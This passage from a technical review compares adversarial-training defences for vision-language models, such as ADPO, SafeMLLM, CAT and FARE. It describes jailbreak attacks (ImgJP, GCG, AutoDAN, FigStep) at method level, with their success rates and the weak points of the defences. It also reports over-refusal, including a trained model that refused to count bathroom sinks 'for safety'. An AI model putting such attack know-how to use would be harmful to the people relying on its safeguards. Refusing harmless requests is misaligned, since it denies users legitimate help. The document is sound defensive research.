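With the fixed refusal, ADPO lowered scores by 4.5 to 10.8 points on MM-Vet, depending on the model, and by 10 to 16 points on LLaVABench, a set of 60 open-ended questions. Accuracy on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, changed by one point or less on LLaVA-1.5 and the newer models. Models have little room to refuse on multiple-choice questions, so testing only on MMStar would have missed most of these losses.

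Most of the drop in general performance disappeared when GPT-4o wrote safe answers that explained why a request was harmful. With these answers, ADPO-CoT lost at most 2.2 points on MM-Vet and 3.4 on LLaVABench, and it remained about as robust. The study doesn't include ordinary DPO trained on the same answers, so the answers may also account for some of ADPO-CoT's robustness.

The perturbations themselves may reduce general performance only slightly. Weng and colleagues also added the attack to identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO, on Qwen2.5-VL. The per-request attack succeeded 9.5% of the time after ordinary IPO and 0.5% after the adversarial version, while the MM-Vet score fell only from 58.0 to 57.6.

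The utility weight α needs separate tuning for each model. It was 30 for LLaVA-1.5, 3 for Qwen2-VL, 0.6 for LLaVA-1.6 and 0.4 for InternVL2. Weng and colleagues chose each value by weighing attack success against the share of MM-Vet questions that the model wrongly treated as harmful. Because they used MM-Vet to select α, the reported MM-Vet scores may be slightly optimistic.

Training with ADPO takes about five times as long as with DPO. On LLaVA-1.5, one iteration took 227 seconds, compared with 45 for DPO and 28 for supervised fine-tuning. One-step attacks would shorten training. When Weng and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM in AT-DPO, the per-request attack's success rate fell from 8.5% to 4.0% on LLaVA-1.5 but rose on the other three models, most noticeably on InternVL2 (from 19.0% to 26.0%). MM-Vet scores were the same or higher on all four models, and robustness did not collapse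 as it can in image classifiers.

### How SafeMLLM works

SafeMLLM places eight free vectors before a harmful request and eight after it. The first eight stand in for an adversarial image and the last eight for an adversarial suffix. The request's own embeddings don't change, and the harmful examples contain no real image.

Each iteration draws four requests from a pool of 100. For every request, GPT-4-turbo writes a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is a tutorial", and a refusal specific to that request. The vectors start as the embeddings of ordinary word tokens, and gradient descent then adjusts them for 40 steps to work on all four requests at once. For request xₙ, write s(y) = log p_θ(y | F, xₙ, B), where F and B are the front and back blocks of vectors. With cₙ for the compliant opening and rₙ for the refusal, the attack minimises

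$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=-\sum_n\Big[s(c_n)+\lambda\log\sigma\big(s(c_n)-s(r_n)\big)\Big]$$

The first term makes compliance more likely. The contrastive term, with weight λ = 0.1, makes compliance more likely than refusal. Yin and colleagues include the contrastive term so that the attack doesn't simply produce meaningless text.

The weight update then fixes F and B and swaps the two answers:

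$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}}=-\sum_n\Big[s(r_n)+\lambda\log\sigma\big(s(r_n)-s(c_n)\big)\Big]$$

A utility loss uses four ordinary image-question pairs from a pool of 500. Training updates low-rank adapters in the language model and in the module that connects it to the image encoder, but leaves the encoder frozen. The 250 iterations take about four hours on one A100 GPU.

Yin and colleagues describe an attack that takes 40 steps of ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, so the distance it moves depends partly on the size of the gradients. If each step used the sign of the gradient instead, the attack would stay within an l-infinity ball of radius 0.04 even without a projection.

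### SafeMLLM's results

The tests covered the 7B and 13B versions of MiniGPT-v4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. ImgJP, VAA (which Weng and colleagues call VisualAdv) and GCG each reuse one optimised image or suffix for many requests, while AutoDAN generates a separate prompt for each one. MM-SafetyBench, like FigStep, puts harmful words into pictures. The table shows average attack success rates over the six models, as judged by GPT-4-turbo.

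| Attack | Test requests | Original | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | 100 | 64.0% | 32.0% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| VAA | 40 | 35.8% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GCG | 100 | 59.0% | 23.2% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 81.2% | 41.3% | 26.0% | 0.2% |
| FigStep | 50 | 35.0% | 26.0% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 162 | 16.5% | 11.4% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

SafeMLLM had the lowest average attack success rate for every attack. Its highest rate on any single model was 6%, for ImgJP on LLaVA-7B. It resisted FigStep even though the harmful training examples contained no pictures of text. The models may have recognised the harmful words in the pictures, or they may have become more likely to refuse any request containing such a picture. Harmless questions in the same format would distinguish the two explanations, but neither study tested any.

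CAT's results are the most relevant to the epsilon-ball because it perturbs text embeddings inside an l2 ball. It also protected against image attacks, but how much depended heavily on the model. CAT cut the average success rate of ImgJP attacks from 67% to 6.5% on the two LLaVA models, from 62.5% to 16.5% on InstructBLIP, and from 62.5% to 36.5% on MiniGPT-v4. Half of these attacks still succeeded on the 13B version of MiniGPT-v4. CAT was less effective against attacks that put harmful words in pictures, and the success rate of one such attack, FigStep, rose from 22% to 28% on MiniGPT-v4-7B.

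R2D2, which trains on optimised text suffixes, gave weaker protection than CAT against all six attacks on average. The gap was widest for AutoDAN, at 41.3% compared with 26.0%. In this setting, training on perturbed embeddings worked better than a much slower search over real tokens, although both methods trained only the language model.

SafeMLLM's advantage over CAT doesn't show that using the ball is a mistake, because SafeMLLM also uses multimodal data for its utility loss, updates the connecting module, adds a contrastive loss and perturbs extra positions instead of the request itself. A fair test of the ball would add a projection step to SafeMLLM and vary the radius while keeping everything else the same, but neither study includes that experiment.

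### What SafeMLLM's ablations separate

Yin and colleagues removed parts of the method and ran ImgJP against the three 13B models. Each loss in the table has an attack version and a defence version, which they removed together.

| Removed | MiniGPT-v4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Front vectors | 5% | 23% | 1% |
| Back vectors | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Target losses | 8% | 20% | 0% |
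| Contrastive losses | 23% | 18% | 0% |

The front vectors mattered more than the back ones, as expected for an image attack, because these models place the image before the text. LLaVA barely changed in any of the tests, so the evidence for each component comes from MiniGPT-v4 and InstructBLIP. Yin and colleagues attribute LLaVA's result to its language model, Vicuna-1.5, which already had some safety training.

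The target losses also keep the answers readable. Without them, the model learned to give both the compliant opening and the refusal very low probabilities, and often produced strings of unrelated words. An attack success rate can miss this failure, because the grader counts an answer as harmful only if it contains detailed harmful content, so gibberish counts as safe.

In further tests on MiniGPT-v4-13B, robustness improved as λ increased to 0.1, then changed by only about 2 points as λ rose to 10. Adding more free vectors also helped at first, but 64 in each block did worse than smaller numbers. Yin and colleagues think so many vectors make training harder.

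Removing the utility loss had the largest effect on ordinary use. GPT-4-turbo scored answers to 100 ordinary image questions from 1 to 10. Without the utility loss, the score fell from 6.81 to 2.10 on MiniGPT-v4 and from 7.34 to 1.97 on InstructBLIP, but only from 7.45 to 7.29 on LLaVA. One of the affected models refused to count the sinks in a bathroom, saying it had to "prioritize safety and well-being". Without ordinary examples to keep them usable, then, adversarial training made two of the three models refuse almost everything.

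### Did SafeMLLM preserve ordinary performance?

With the utility loss in place, SafeMLLM's MM-Vet scores were about the same as the originals or higher:

| Model | Original | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 32.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 32.5 |
| LLaVA-13B | 36.0 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 37.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 29.8 | 27.8 | 29.4 | 29.1 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 27.8 | 24.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 |
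| MiniGPT-v4-7B | 21.8 | 14.6 | 18.7 | 22.2 |
| MiniGPT-v4-13B | 20.8 | 19.9 | 20.4 | 22.8 |

Adversarial training probably did not make these models better at understanding images. The 500 ordinary examples, which came from LLaVA's instruction data and had answers written by GPT-4, may have taught the older models to write fuller answers. On InstructBLIP-13B, the MM-Vet score for language generation rose from 10.4 to 26.1. Some component scores also fell, which the totals do not show. On InstructBLIP-7B, the score for reading text in images fell from 22.6 to 13.5.

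On LLaVA-1.5 7B, SafeMLLM raised the MM-Vet score by 0.3 points, while ADPO with a fixed refusal lowered it by 5.7. The wording of the refusals may explain much of the difference, since a single stock sentence is probably easier for a model to overuse. SafeMLLM trains on varied refusals that address each request, and ADPO lost only 0.7 points when it used reasoned refusals.

Small differences in these scores mean little, though. The two studies gave the untrained model MM-Vet scores of 32.2 and 29.9, a larger gap than most of SafeMLLM's gains. The benchmark has only 217 questions, and a language model grades the answers.

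### How far do the results generalise?

The evidence for SafeMLLM against image attacks is weaker than the number of test requests suggests. ImgJP optimises one image on 25 requests and reuses it for the 100 test requests, so a single weak image could make all 100 attempts fail. Zero successes therefore don't rule out a true success rate above about 3.6%, as they normally would. The same problem affects VAA and GCG. Repeating each attack from several starting points would improve the estimate more than adding requests.

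Yin and colleagues also did not run an attack that optimises a separate image for each request. Weng and colleagues' results after supervised fine-tuning show that this kind of attack can be much stronger. ADPO's results are more informative here because each of its 200 requests had its own optimised image.

The white-box attacks in both studies used the defended model's own gradients, which makes them harder to withstand than attacks transferred from another model. But Yin and colleagues ran each attack with the settings from its original paper and did not redesign it to exploit SafeMLLM. Li and colleagues note that many multimodal defences have been tested only against static attacks like these. ImgJP and GCG also optimise for a compliant opening, which SafeMLLM trains the model to avoid, so an attack with a different target might work better.

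ADPO and SafeMLLM can't be compared directly because neither study tested the other's method, and the two used different requests and graders. All the models have between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the newest, Qwen2.5-VL, came out in early 2025. Even among these small models, the success rate of attacks did not always fall to near zero. With ADPO, it was still 9.0% on InternVL2, the highest of the five models tested.

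To look for changes inside LLaVA-1.5, Weng and colleagues also projected the language model's last hidden states onto a plane and compared harmful requests with and without an attack. In the original model, the attacks moved harmful requests towards the cluster of harmless ones. After ADPO, the attacked requests stayed closer to the harmful cluster, but supervised fine-tuning did not have this effect. This suggests that the ADPO-trained model still represented the requests as harmful, but a two-dimensional projection can't show whether that representation caused the refusals.

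### Later versions and newer defences

As of December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated either study or published tests of an embedding-space defence on the vision-language models now in wide use. Most of the later evidence comes from the original groups. In November 2025, Weng and colleagues published an expanded version of ADPO that added Qwen2-VL, InternVL2 and Qwen2.5-VL to the original two LLaVA models.

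Yin and colleagues presented SafeMLLM at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. An online summary of the CVPR paper lists smaller differences between the methods than the 2025 version does. In the summary, ImgJP's average success rate fell from 51.3% to 5.2% with SafeMLLM and to 11.3% with CAT. If the summary is accurate, SafeMLLM's lead over CAT on this attack shrank from 18 percentage points to 6, and training the language model alone achieved most of the improvement.

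*E2AT* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines image perturbations with token-level perturbations. Li and colleagues describe an earlier version of the method as adversarial training of both the projector and the language model. *Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the architecture instead of training against perturbations. Its model converts visual representations into entries from a fixed set, which removes the continuous values that make gradient attacks on images easy.

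A 2026 result from Malik and colleagues suggests that stopping jailbreaks is easier than making a model interpret images correctly under attack. When they applied adversarial training directly to a vision-language model with a standard CLIP encoder, it performed worse on both clean and attacked images. They conclude that the encoder must be robust first, because most of the damage from the perturbation occurs there. SafeMLLM leaves the encoder frozen and still stops most jailbreaks, which is possible because a model can refuse a harmful text request without understanding the accompanying image. A model trained with SafeMLLM could therefore resist jailbreaks and still misdescribe an altered photograph.

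## How does perturbing embeddings compare with perturbing pixels?

Training on perturbed embeddings takes less time than training on perturbed pixels, and in one of two direct comparisons it stopped image jailbreaks about equally well. Its main weakness is that the perturbation enters after the image encoder, so the encoder never learns to resist altered images. A model needs an encoder with that resistance to describe images correctly under attack.

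### SafeMLLM's comparison

Yin and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 in three ways and attacked each version with ImgJP. Standard SafeMLLM optimises only its free vectors. The pixel version replaces the eight front vectors with a real image and optimises the image's pixels together with the back vectors. The hidden-layer version perturbs the image and text tokens at the input embeddings and at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

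| Model | What the training attack changes | Seconds per iteration | GPU memory | ImgJP success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | Pixels and back vectors | 84.4 | 32.9 GB | 5% |
| LLaVA-7B | Input embeddings and hidden layers | 55.7 | 31.9 GB | 10% |
| LLaVA-7B | Free vectors | 20.7 | 30.3 GB | 6% |
| LLaVA-13B | Pixels and back vectors | 263.6 | 66.1 GB | 0% |
| LLaVA-13B | Input embeddings and hidden layers | 192.4 | 64.2 GB | 3% |
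| LLaVA-13B | Free vectors | 38.7 | 57.5 GB | 0% |

At these speeds, 250 iterations on the 13B model take about 18 hours with pixels, 13 hours with hidden layers and less than 3 hours with free vectors. The three methods differ much less in memory use.

Most of the saving comes from a shorter sequence. The image's 576 tokens must pass through the language model at every attack step, whereas SafeMLLM replaces them with eight. The hidden-layer version keeps all 576 tokens, and it took 34% less time than the pixel version on the 7B model and 27% less on the 13B model. Even that gap seems large, given that the encoder is so much smaller than the language model, so implementation details may account for some of it. A developer who runs PGD on the embeddings of real images can therefore expect to save perhaps a third of the time, compared with the 85% that SafeMLLM saved on the 13B model.

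The differences in attack success are too small to rank the methods. On the 7B model, pixels and free vectors differ by one request in 100, and the hidden-layer version's 10% could also be due to chance. Still, pixel training showed no advantage against ImgJP, which attacks through the image, where pixel training should help most.

### ADPO's comparison

Weng and colleagues tested the perturbation sites against the more demanding per-request image attack. Their hidden-layer version of ADPO starts at layer 8, so it leaves the input embeddings unperturbed. The table gives success rates for this attack and for jailbreak text shown with a related image, followed by the MM-Vet score for ordinary image questions.

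| Model | Training | Image per request | Text with related image | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | None | 84.0% | 42.0% | 29.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | DPO | 33.0% | 9.6% | 28.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | ADPO, pixels | 0.5% | 0.2% | 24.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | ADPO, hidden layers | 2.0% | 2.2% | 25.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | None | 48.5% | 56.2% | 43.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | DPO | 7.0% | 27.1% | 38.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | ADPO, pixels | 0.0% | 8.4% | 37.6 |
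| LLaVA-1.6 7B | ADPO, hidden layers | 10.5% | 24.9% | 42.6 |

The hidden-layer version nearly matched the pixel version on LLaVA-1.5. On LLaVA-1.6, it kept almost all of the model's ordinary ability but resisted the image attack no better than DPO without adversarial search. It did better than DPO against requests that combine a harmful image with text, cutting their success rate from 7.1% to zero.

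Weng and colleagues introduced the hidden-layer search partly to cover attacks through text, which a pixel search does not change. Surprisingly, the pixel version resisted jailbreak text better on both models.

Hidden-layer perturbations helped even less in AT-DPO, the reduced method that attacks the model only during the DPO stage. On LLaVA-1.5, the per-request attack succeeded 31.5% of the time against the hidden-layer version, 8.5% against the pixel version and 33.0% against ordinary DPO. Weng and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to adversarial patterns specific to the hidden layers.

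The radius may also have been a poor choice. The version that Weng and colleagues published in November 2025 adds a constraint set to the formula for the hidden-layer search but defines that set only for pixels, so the size of the hidden-layer perturbations is unclear. The layers below the eighth also received only clean inputs during training, so they could not learn to damp a disturbance. Perturbing the input embeddings would avoid this problem, so ADPO's result is weak evidence against using an epsilon-ball there.

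### Training the encoder instead

FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, trains only the image encoder. It uses the loss given earlier, which keeps the encoder's output on an attacked image close to the original output and requires no labels or captions. Features of clean images also stay close to their original values, so a developer can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the projector or the language model. Training took two passes through ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used about 0.2% as much computation as training CLIP.

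An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match attacked ImageNet images with their class names. Its loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, so lengths can drift during training. The drift is harmless when classifying images by cosine similarity, but not in LLaVA, which uses the embeddings without normalizing their length.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 7B with each encoder under white-box l-infinity attacks on pixels. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The other columns show accuracy on questions about images.

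| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, radius 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE, radius 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| FARE, radius 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

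FARE kept much more of the clean performance than TeCoA at the same training radius, with similar or better robustness. Doubling FARE's radius lowered caption scores on clean images by 7.5 points and raised them under the larger attack by 9.9 points. Only the encoders trained at 4/255 fully resisted targeted attacks, such as the one that made LLaVA send users to a web address.

### Does staying close to CLIP limit robustness?

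Malik and colleagues argue that FARE is convenient because its encoder must reproduce CLIP's original embeddings, but that this requirement leaves the encoder little freedom to become robust. They dropped the requirement and trained LLaVA-1.5 7B with encoders that other groups had already trained against attacks.

To choose among these encoders, they fitted a linear map from each encoder's features to CLIP's. They then used the mapped features to match images with class names while attacking the images within a pixel radius of 1/255. Encoders adversarially trained at large scale on images and text from the web kept much of CLIP's ability to match images with text, while those adversarially trained only on ImageNet did much worse. The test takes far less compute than training a full vision-language model, and it correctly predicted which encoders would work well inside LLaVA.

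The next table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four sets of questions, with 500 images from each. All attacks change pixels within an l-infinity ball. The columns marked "strong" give results for a more thorough attack that uses several correct answers for each image, then attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. AdvXLCLIP-L is a web-trained encoder of the same size as LLaVA's usual one.

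| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Captions, 8/255 strong | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 | Questions, 8/255 | Questions, 8/255 strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE, radius 4/255 | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 30.9% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 26.1% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
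| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 43.0% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, plus adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 43.0% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

Under the strong attack, AdvXLCLIP-L beat FARE by 28.5 points on captioning and 11.7 percentage points on question answering, and it did better on clean images too. FARE's caption score fell from 39.0 to 13.0 under a more thorough attack at the same radius, so a robustness score means little without the details of the attack.

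The web-trained encoder clearly did better, but these results don't isolate the cause. Unlike FARE, AdvXLCLIP-L wasn't required to stay close to CLIP, and it also had far more adversarial training on more varied data. The ImageNet-only encoder didn't have that requirement either, and it did worse than FARE, although it is a smaller model. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one encoder on the same web data, with and without a penalty for moving away from CLIP's embeddings.

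The advantage held up in other tests. Targeted attacks, which try to force a chosen caption, succeeded almost every time against the original CLIP and usually against FARE at 8/255, but rarely against the models built on AdvXLCLIP-L. Those models also produced much less toxic text under white-box image jailbreaks, without any training on jailbreaks. The encoder helped in OpenFlamingo too, a vision-language model that feeds image features to the language model through cross-attention instead of placing them in the input sequence.

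### Adversarial training inside the full model

The last row of the table adds a second round of adversarial training. Malik and colleagues attacked the pixels during LLaVA's instruction tuning, using three PGD steps and an l-infinity radius of 4/255. The attack made the correct answer less likely, and the weight updates trained the projector and language model to give that answer despite the attack. The encoder stayed frozen. Under the strong attack, the second round raised scores by 1.9 points on captions and 4.3 percentage points on questions. On clean images, scores fell by 4.0 points on captions and 2.4 percentage points on questions.

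Several variations failed to improve on this. Attacking the images during the earlier stage of training, when only the projector learns, gave no clear benefit. Updating the encoder as well lowered the caption score under the strong attack from 43.5 to 35.1, apparently because it damaged features that were already robust. Five PGD steps did slightly worse than three, and using one step lowered the caption score by 1.4 points and the question-answering score by 2.9 percentage points.

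The same training failed with the original CLIP encoder. The clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and clean question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Both scores were zero under the strong attack.

An explanation for the failure comes from how far the attack moves the visual tokens. Malik and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the projected features of clean and attacked images. It averaged about 0.53 with the original CLIP and 0.95 with their adversarially trained model. If a token h and its attacked version h′ have cosine similarity c, where c is positive, the distance between them is at least

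$$\|h'-h\|_2\;\ge\;\|h\|_2\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

An l2 ball around a typical token would therefore need a radius of at least 85% of the token's length to cover the attack on the original CLIP, and at least 31% for the robust model. These figures assume that a typical token has the average similarity, and some tokens must move further.

A radius of 85% almost reaches the zero vector, so a ball that large certainly contains embeddings with other meanings. The pixel ball of 4/255 looks tiny to a person, but after the original encoder it has much the same effect as an enormous ball in embedding space. The language model is then trained to describe a bus from tokens that may no longer represent one. It can only learn to guess or to rely less on the image, which would explain why it also gets worse on clean pictures.

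Refusing a harmful request doesn't require understanding the image, so ADPO could succeed with pixel attacks on ordinary LLaVA models while Malik and colleagues' training failed on one such model.

The calculation also shows a limit of using an epsilon-ball in embedding space for a developer who wants correct answers under attack. With the original encoder, no radius large enough to cover the pixel attack would plausibly preserve the image's meaning. A robust encoder makes covering the attack more realistic, but even 31% is well above the 5% to 10% of embedding length that CAT uses for text.

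### Other ways to divide the work

Preference optimisation can also train the encoder. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025) designed *AdPO* to reduce the loss of clean performance that adversarial fine-tuning usually causes. It trains the encoder so that the model prefers the correct output for a clean image and rejects the output that an attack produces. AdPO is unrelated to the similarly named ADPO, which trains models to refuse harmful requests. In tests by Malik and colleagues, AdPO outperformed FARE on clean and attacked images, but it was about as limited as FARE under the strong attack.

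*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) takes a more favourable view of CLIP's original features. Its method, DAFT, uses two training signals. To keep the encoder from overfitting, the first pulls the features of an attacked image towards those that the frozen original encoder computes for the clean image, much as FARE does. The second keeps the attacked image aligned with text that describes it, since strong attacks target the link between image and language. The attack and the weight update both use the combined objective.

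DAFT and the work of Malik and colleagues differ on whether the original CLIP features help or hinder. Both could be right, depending on the amount of training data. Fine-tuning on a modest dataset may require the original features to preserve general knowledge, whereas adversarial training on web-scale data can build that knowledge from scratch.

E2AT, the jailbreak defence by Lu and colleagues, trains the projector alongside the language model, so the projector can learn to weaken distorted image features before they reach the language model. Perturbing the input embeddings can't train the projector to do this, because the perturbations are added after it. Malik and colleagues also got their best results by training both the projector and the language model, although they were aiming for correct answers rather than refusals.

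### Which site suits which threat?

For a developer who mainly wants to stop jailbreaks, training on free embedding vectors takes the least compute. In SafeMLLM's comparison, pixel training was no better against the one attack tested. If attackers have the weights and can optimise a new image for every request, the evidence is stronger for ADPO's pixel version. That version is much slower to train than ordinary DPO, but the hidden-layer version is not a safe substitute, given its results on LLaVA-1.6.

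If the danger is altered images that make the model misread a road sign or a medical scan, the developer should start with the encoder. FARE suits a small budget because the rest of the model needs no retraining. A developer with enough compute to repeat LLaVA's training will get much better results from a web-trained robust encoder. The weights of one such encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, are public, so the part that takes the most compute is already done. Adding three-step pixel attacks to instruction tuning then brings a fairly small further gain, but requires about four times as many passes through the model in that stage.

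An epsilon-ball around the visual tokens might be useful in that last stage. With the encoder and projector frozen, the developer could compute each image's tokens once, store them, and run the attack on the language model alone. Going by the similarity figures, a reasonable starting radius might be about a third of each token's length. Malik and colleagues perturbed only pixels, so it isn't known whether perturbing tokens would match their gains.

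A developer who can't retrain the model can add random noise to each incoming image. In tests by Malik and colleagues, this raised the original CLIP model's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. The noise defence worked even when the attacker knew about it and averaged over many noisy copies, but not when the attacker could adapt fully to it. Warning the model in its prompt that the image might be adversarial helped very little unless the encoder was already robust.

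## Does adversarial training lower clean accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy in image classifiers trained on perturbed pixels. The best robust classifiers have closed much of the gap since 2017, but they still make more mistakes on ordinary images than the best standard ones. Training on perturbed embeddings has done better when the aim was to improve ordinary performance, and two such methods, FreeLB and VILLA, produced small gains. Jailbreak defences can reduce ordinary performance a lot or hardly at all, and part of the reduction comes from refusing harmless requests rather than from lost ability.

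### Why robustness might have to cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple classification problem in which no classifier can be both almost perfectly accurate and robust. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, one strong feature x₁ and d weak features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

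With p = 0.95, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. A single weak feature is nearly useless, because its mean η is tiny compared with its standard deviation of 1. But the average of all d weak features has the same mean and a standard deviation of 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, the mean is three of these standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

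An l-infinity attack of radius 2η can shift every weak feature by −2ηy, which moves its mean from ηy to −ηy. The average of the weak features then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, so the radius is only 0.06, which is small next to the strong feature's value of ±1.

The theorem covers every classifier, including those that combine the features in some cleverer way. If e is the clean error rate and the attack radius is at least 2η, then

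$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

This is because an attacked example with label +1 and a strong feature of +1 has weak features that follow the distribution of the −1 class, so it looks just like a clean −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier can't tell the two apart, so it can get one right only by getting the other wrong. Attacked examples of this kind make up 95% of their class, while the clean look-alikes make up only 5% of theirs. Each added percentage point of clean error can therefore raise robust accuracy by at most 95/5 = 19 points, and the remaining examples give a smaller gain per point.

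In this example, a classifier's robust accuracy is at most 19 times its clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the strong feature. More training data can't remove this limit, because the limit comes from the data distribution. Robustness still lowers clean accuracy by only about five points here.

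The conflict also depends on the radius. A smaller attack of radius ε leaves the weak features with a mean of (η − ε)y, so their average may still be useful. For η = 3/√d, a classifier that uses only this average has the following accuracy:

| Attack radius | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| η/10 | 99.7% |
| η/3 | 97.7% |
| η | 50% |
| 2η | 0.1% |

At a tenth of η, a developer gives up almost nothing by training against the attack.

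Real images don't separate neatly into strong and weak features, but Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Standard training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label. Adding more of these pixels to the input raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

### TRADES and its adjustable loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the error under attack into two parts:

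$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an allowed perturbation can change the answer. A model with 87% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy has a natural error of 13% and a boundary error of 42%, so most of its failures under attack come from inputs it classifies correctly when they are clean.

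Reducing a classifier's error under attack can increase its error on clean inputs. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a line divided into segments of length ε whose labels alternate between +1 and −1. A classifier that labels every segment correctly makes no clean errors, but an attacker can fool it on every input. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, so it is more robust than the first.

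Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),\,y)\;+\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x),\,f(x'))$$

The first term trains the model to classify the clean input correctly. The second trains the model to give the same prediction throughout the ball. This term doesn't use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images. The search for x′ has to start slightly away from x, because the two predictions are identical at x and the gradient there is zero. Mądry and colleagues' loss compares only the perturbed prediction with the label, so it has no parameter for balancing the two errors.

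Zhang and colleagues varied 1/λ for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used an l-infinity radius of 0.031, or about 8/255, for both training and testing.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first gains in robustness lower clean accuracy only slightly. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 0.4 added 15 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points, but raising it from 2 to 5 added only 2.4 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5. The trade-off also depends heavily on the task. On handwritten digits, with a radius of 0.1, the whole sweep lowered clean accuracy by just 0.25 points.

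### Does the argument apply to real images?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that real image classes are further apart than the usual attack radius. If any two images from different classes are more than 2r apart, then by the triangle inequality, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class will still be right after any perturbation of size r or less. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply to such data, because an attacked image of one class can't be identical to a clean image of another.

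This shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not that anyone can train one from a limited number of images. The trade-off seen in practice could then come from the training methods and the amount of training data rather than from the images themselves.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked people to classify images that had fooled their best model at the usual radius of 8/255. From this small study, they estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images. An altered photograph of a horse can become ambiguous without coming close to any real photograph of a deer, so a gap between real photographs of different classes doesn't guarantee that the original labels still fit the altered ones.

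More data narrows the gap. Tsipras and colleagues cite work by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) suggesting that robust models may need more training data than standard ones. RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack (a standard set of four attacks), lists two models with the same architecture from the same 2020 paper. The model trained without extra data had 85.3% clean accuracy and 57.1% robust accuracy, while the one trained with extra data had 91.1% and 65.9%. Since both figures rose, at least part of the apparent trade-off came from a shortage of data.

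### How large is the gap now?

The table shows how CIFAR-10 results have changed since the early work of Mądry and colleagues. All results are from RobustBench and use an l-infinity radius of 8/255, except TRADES, which uses 0.031.

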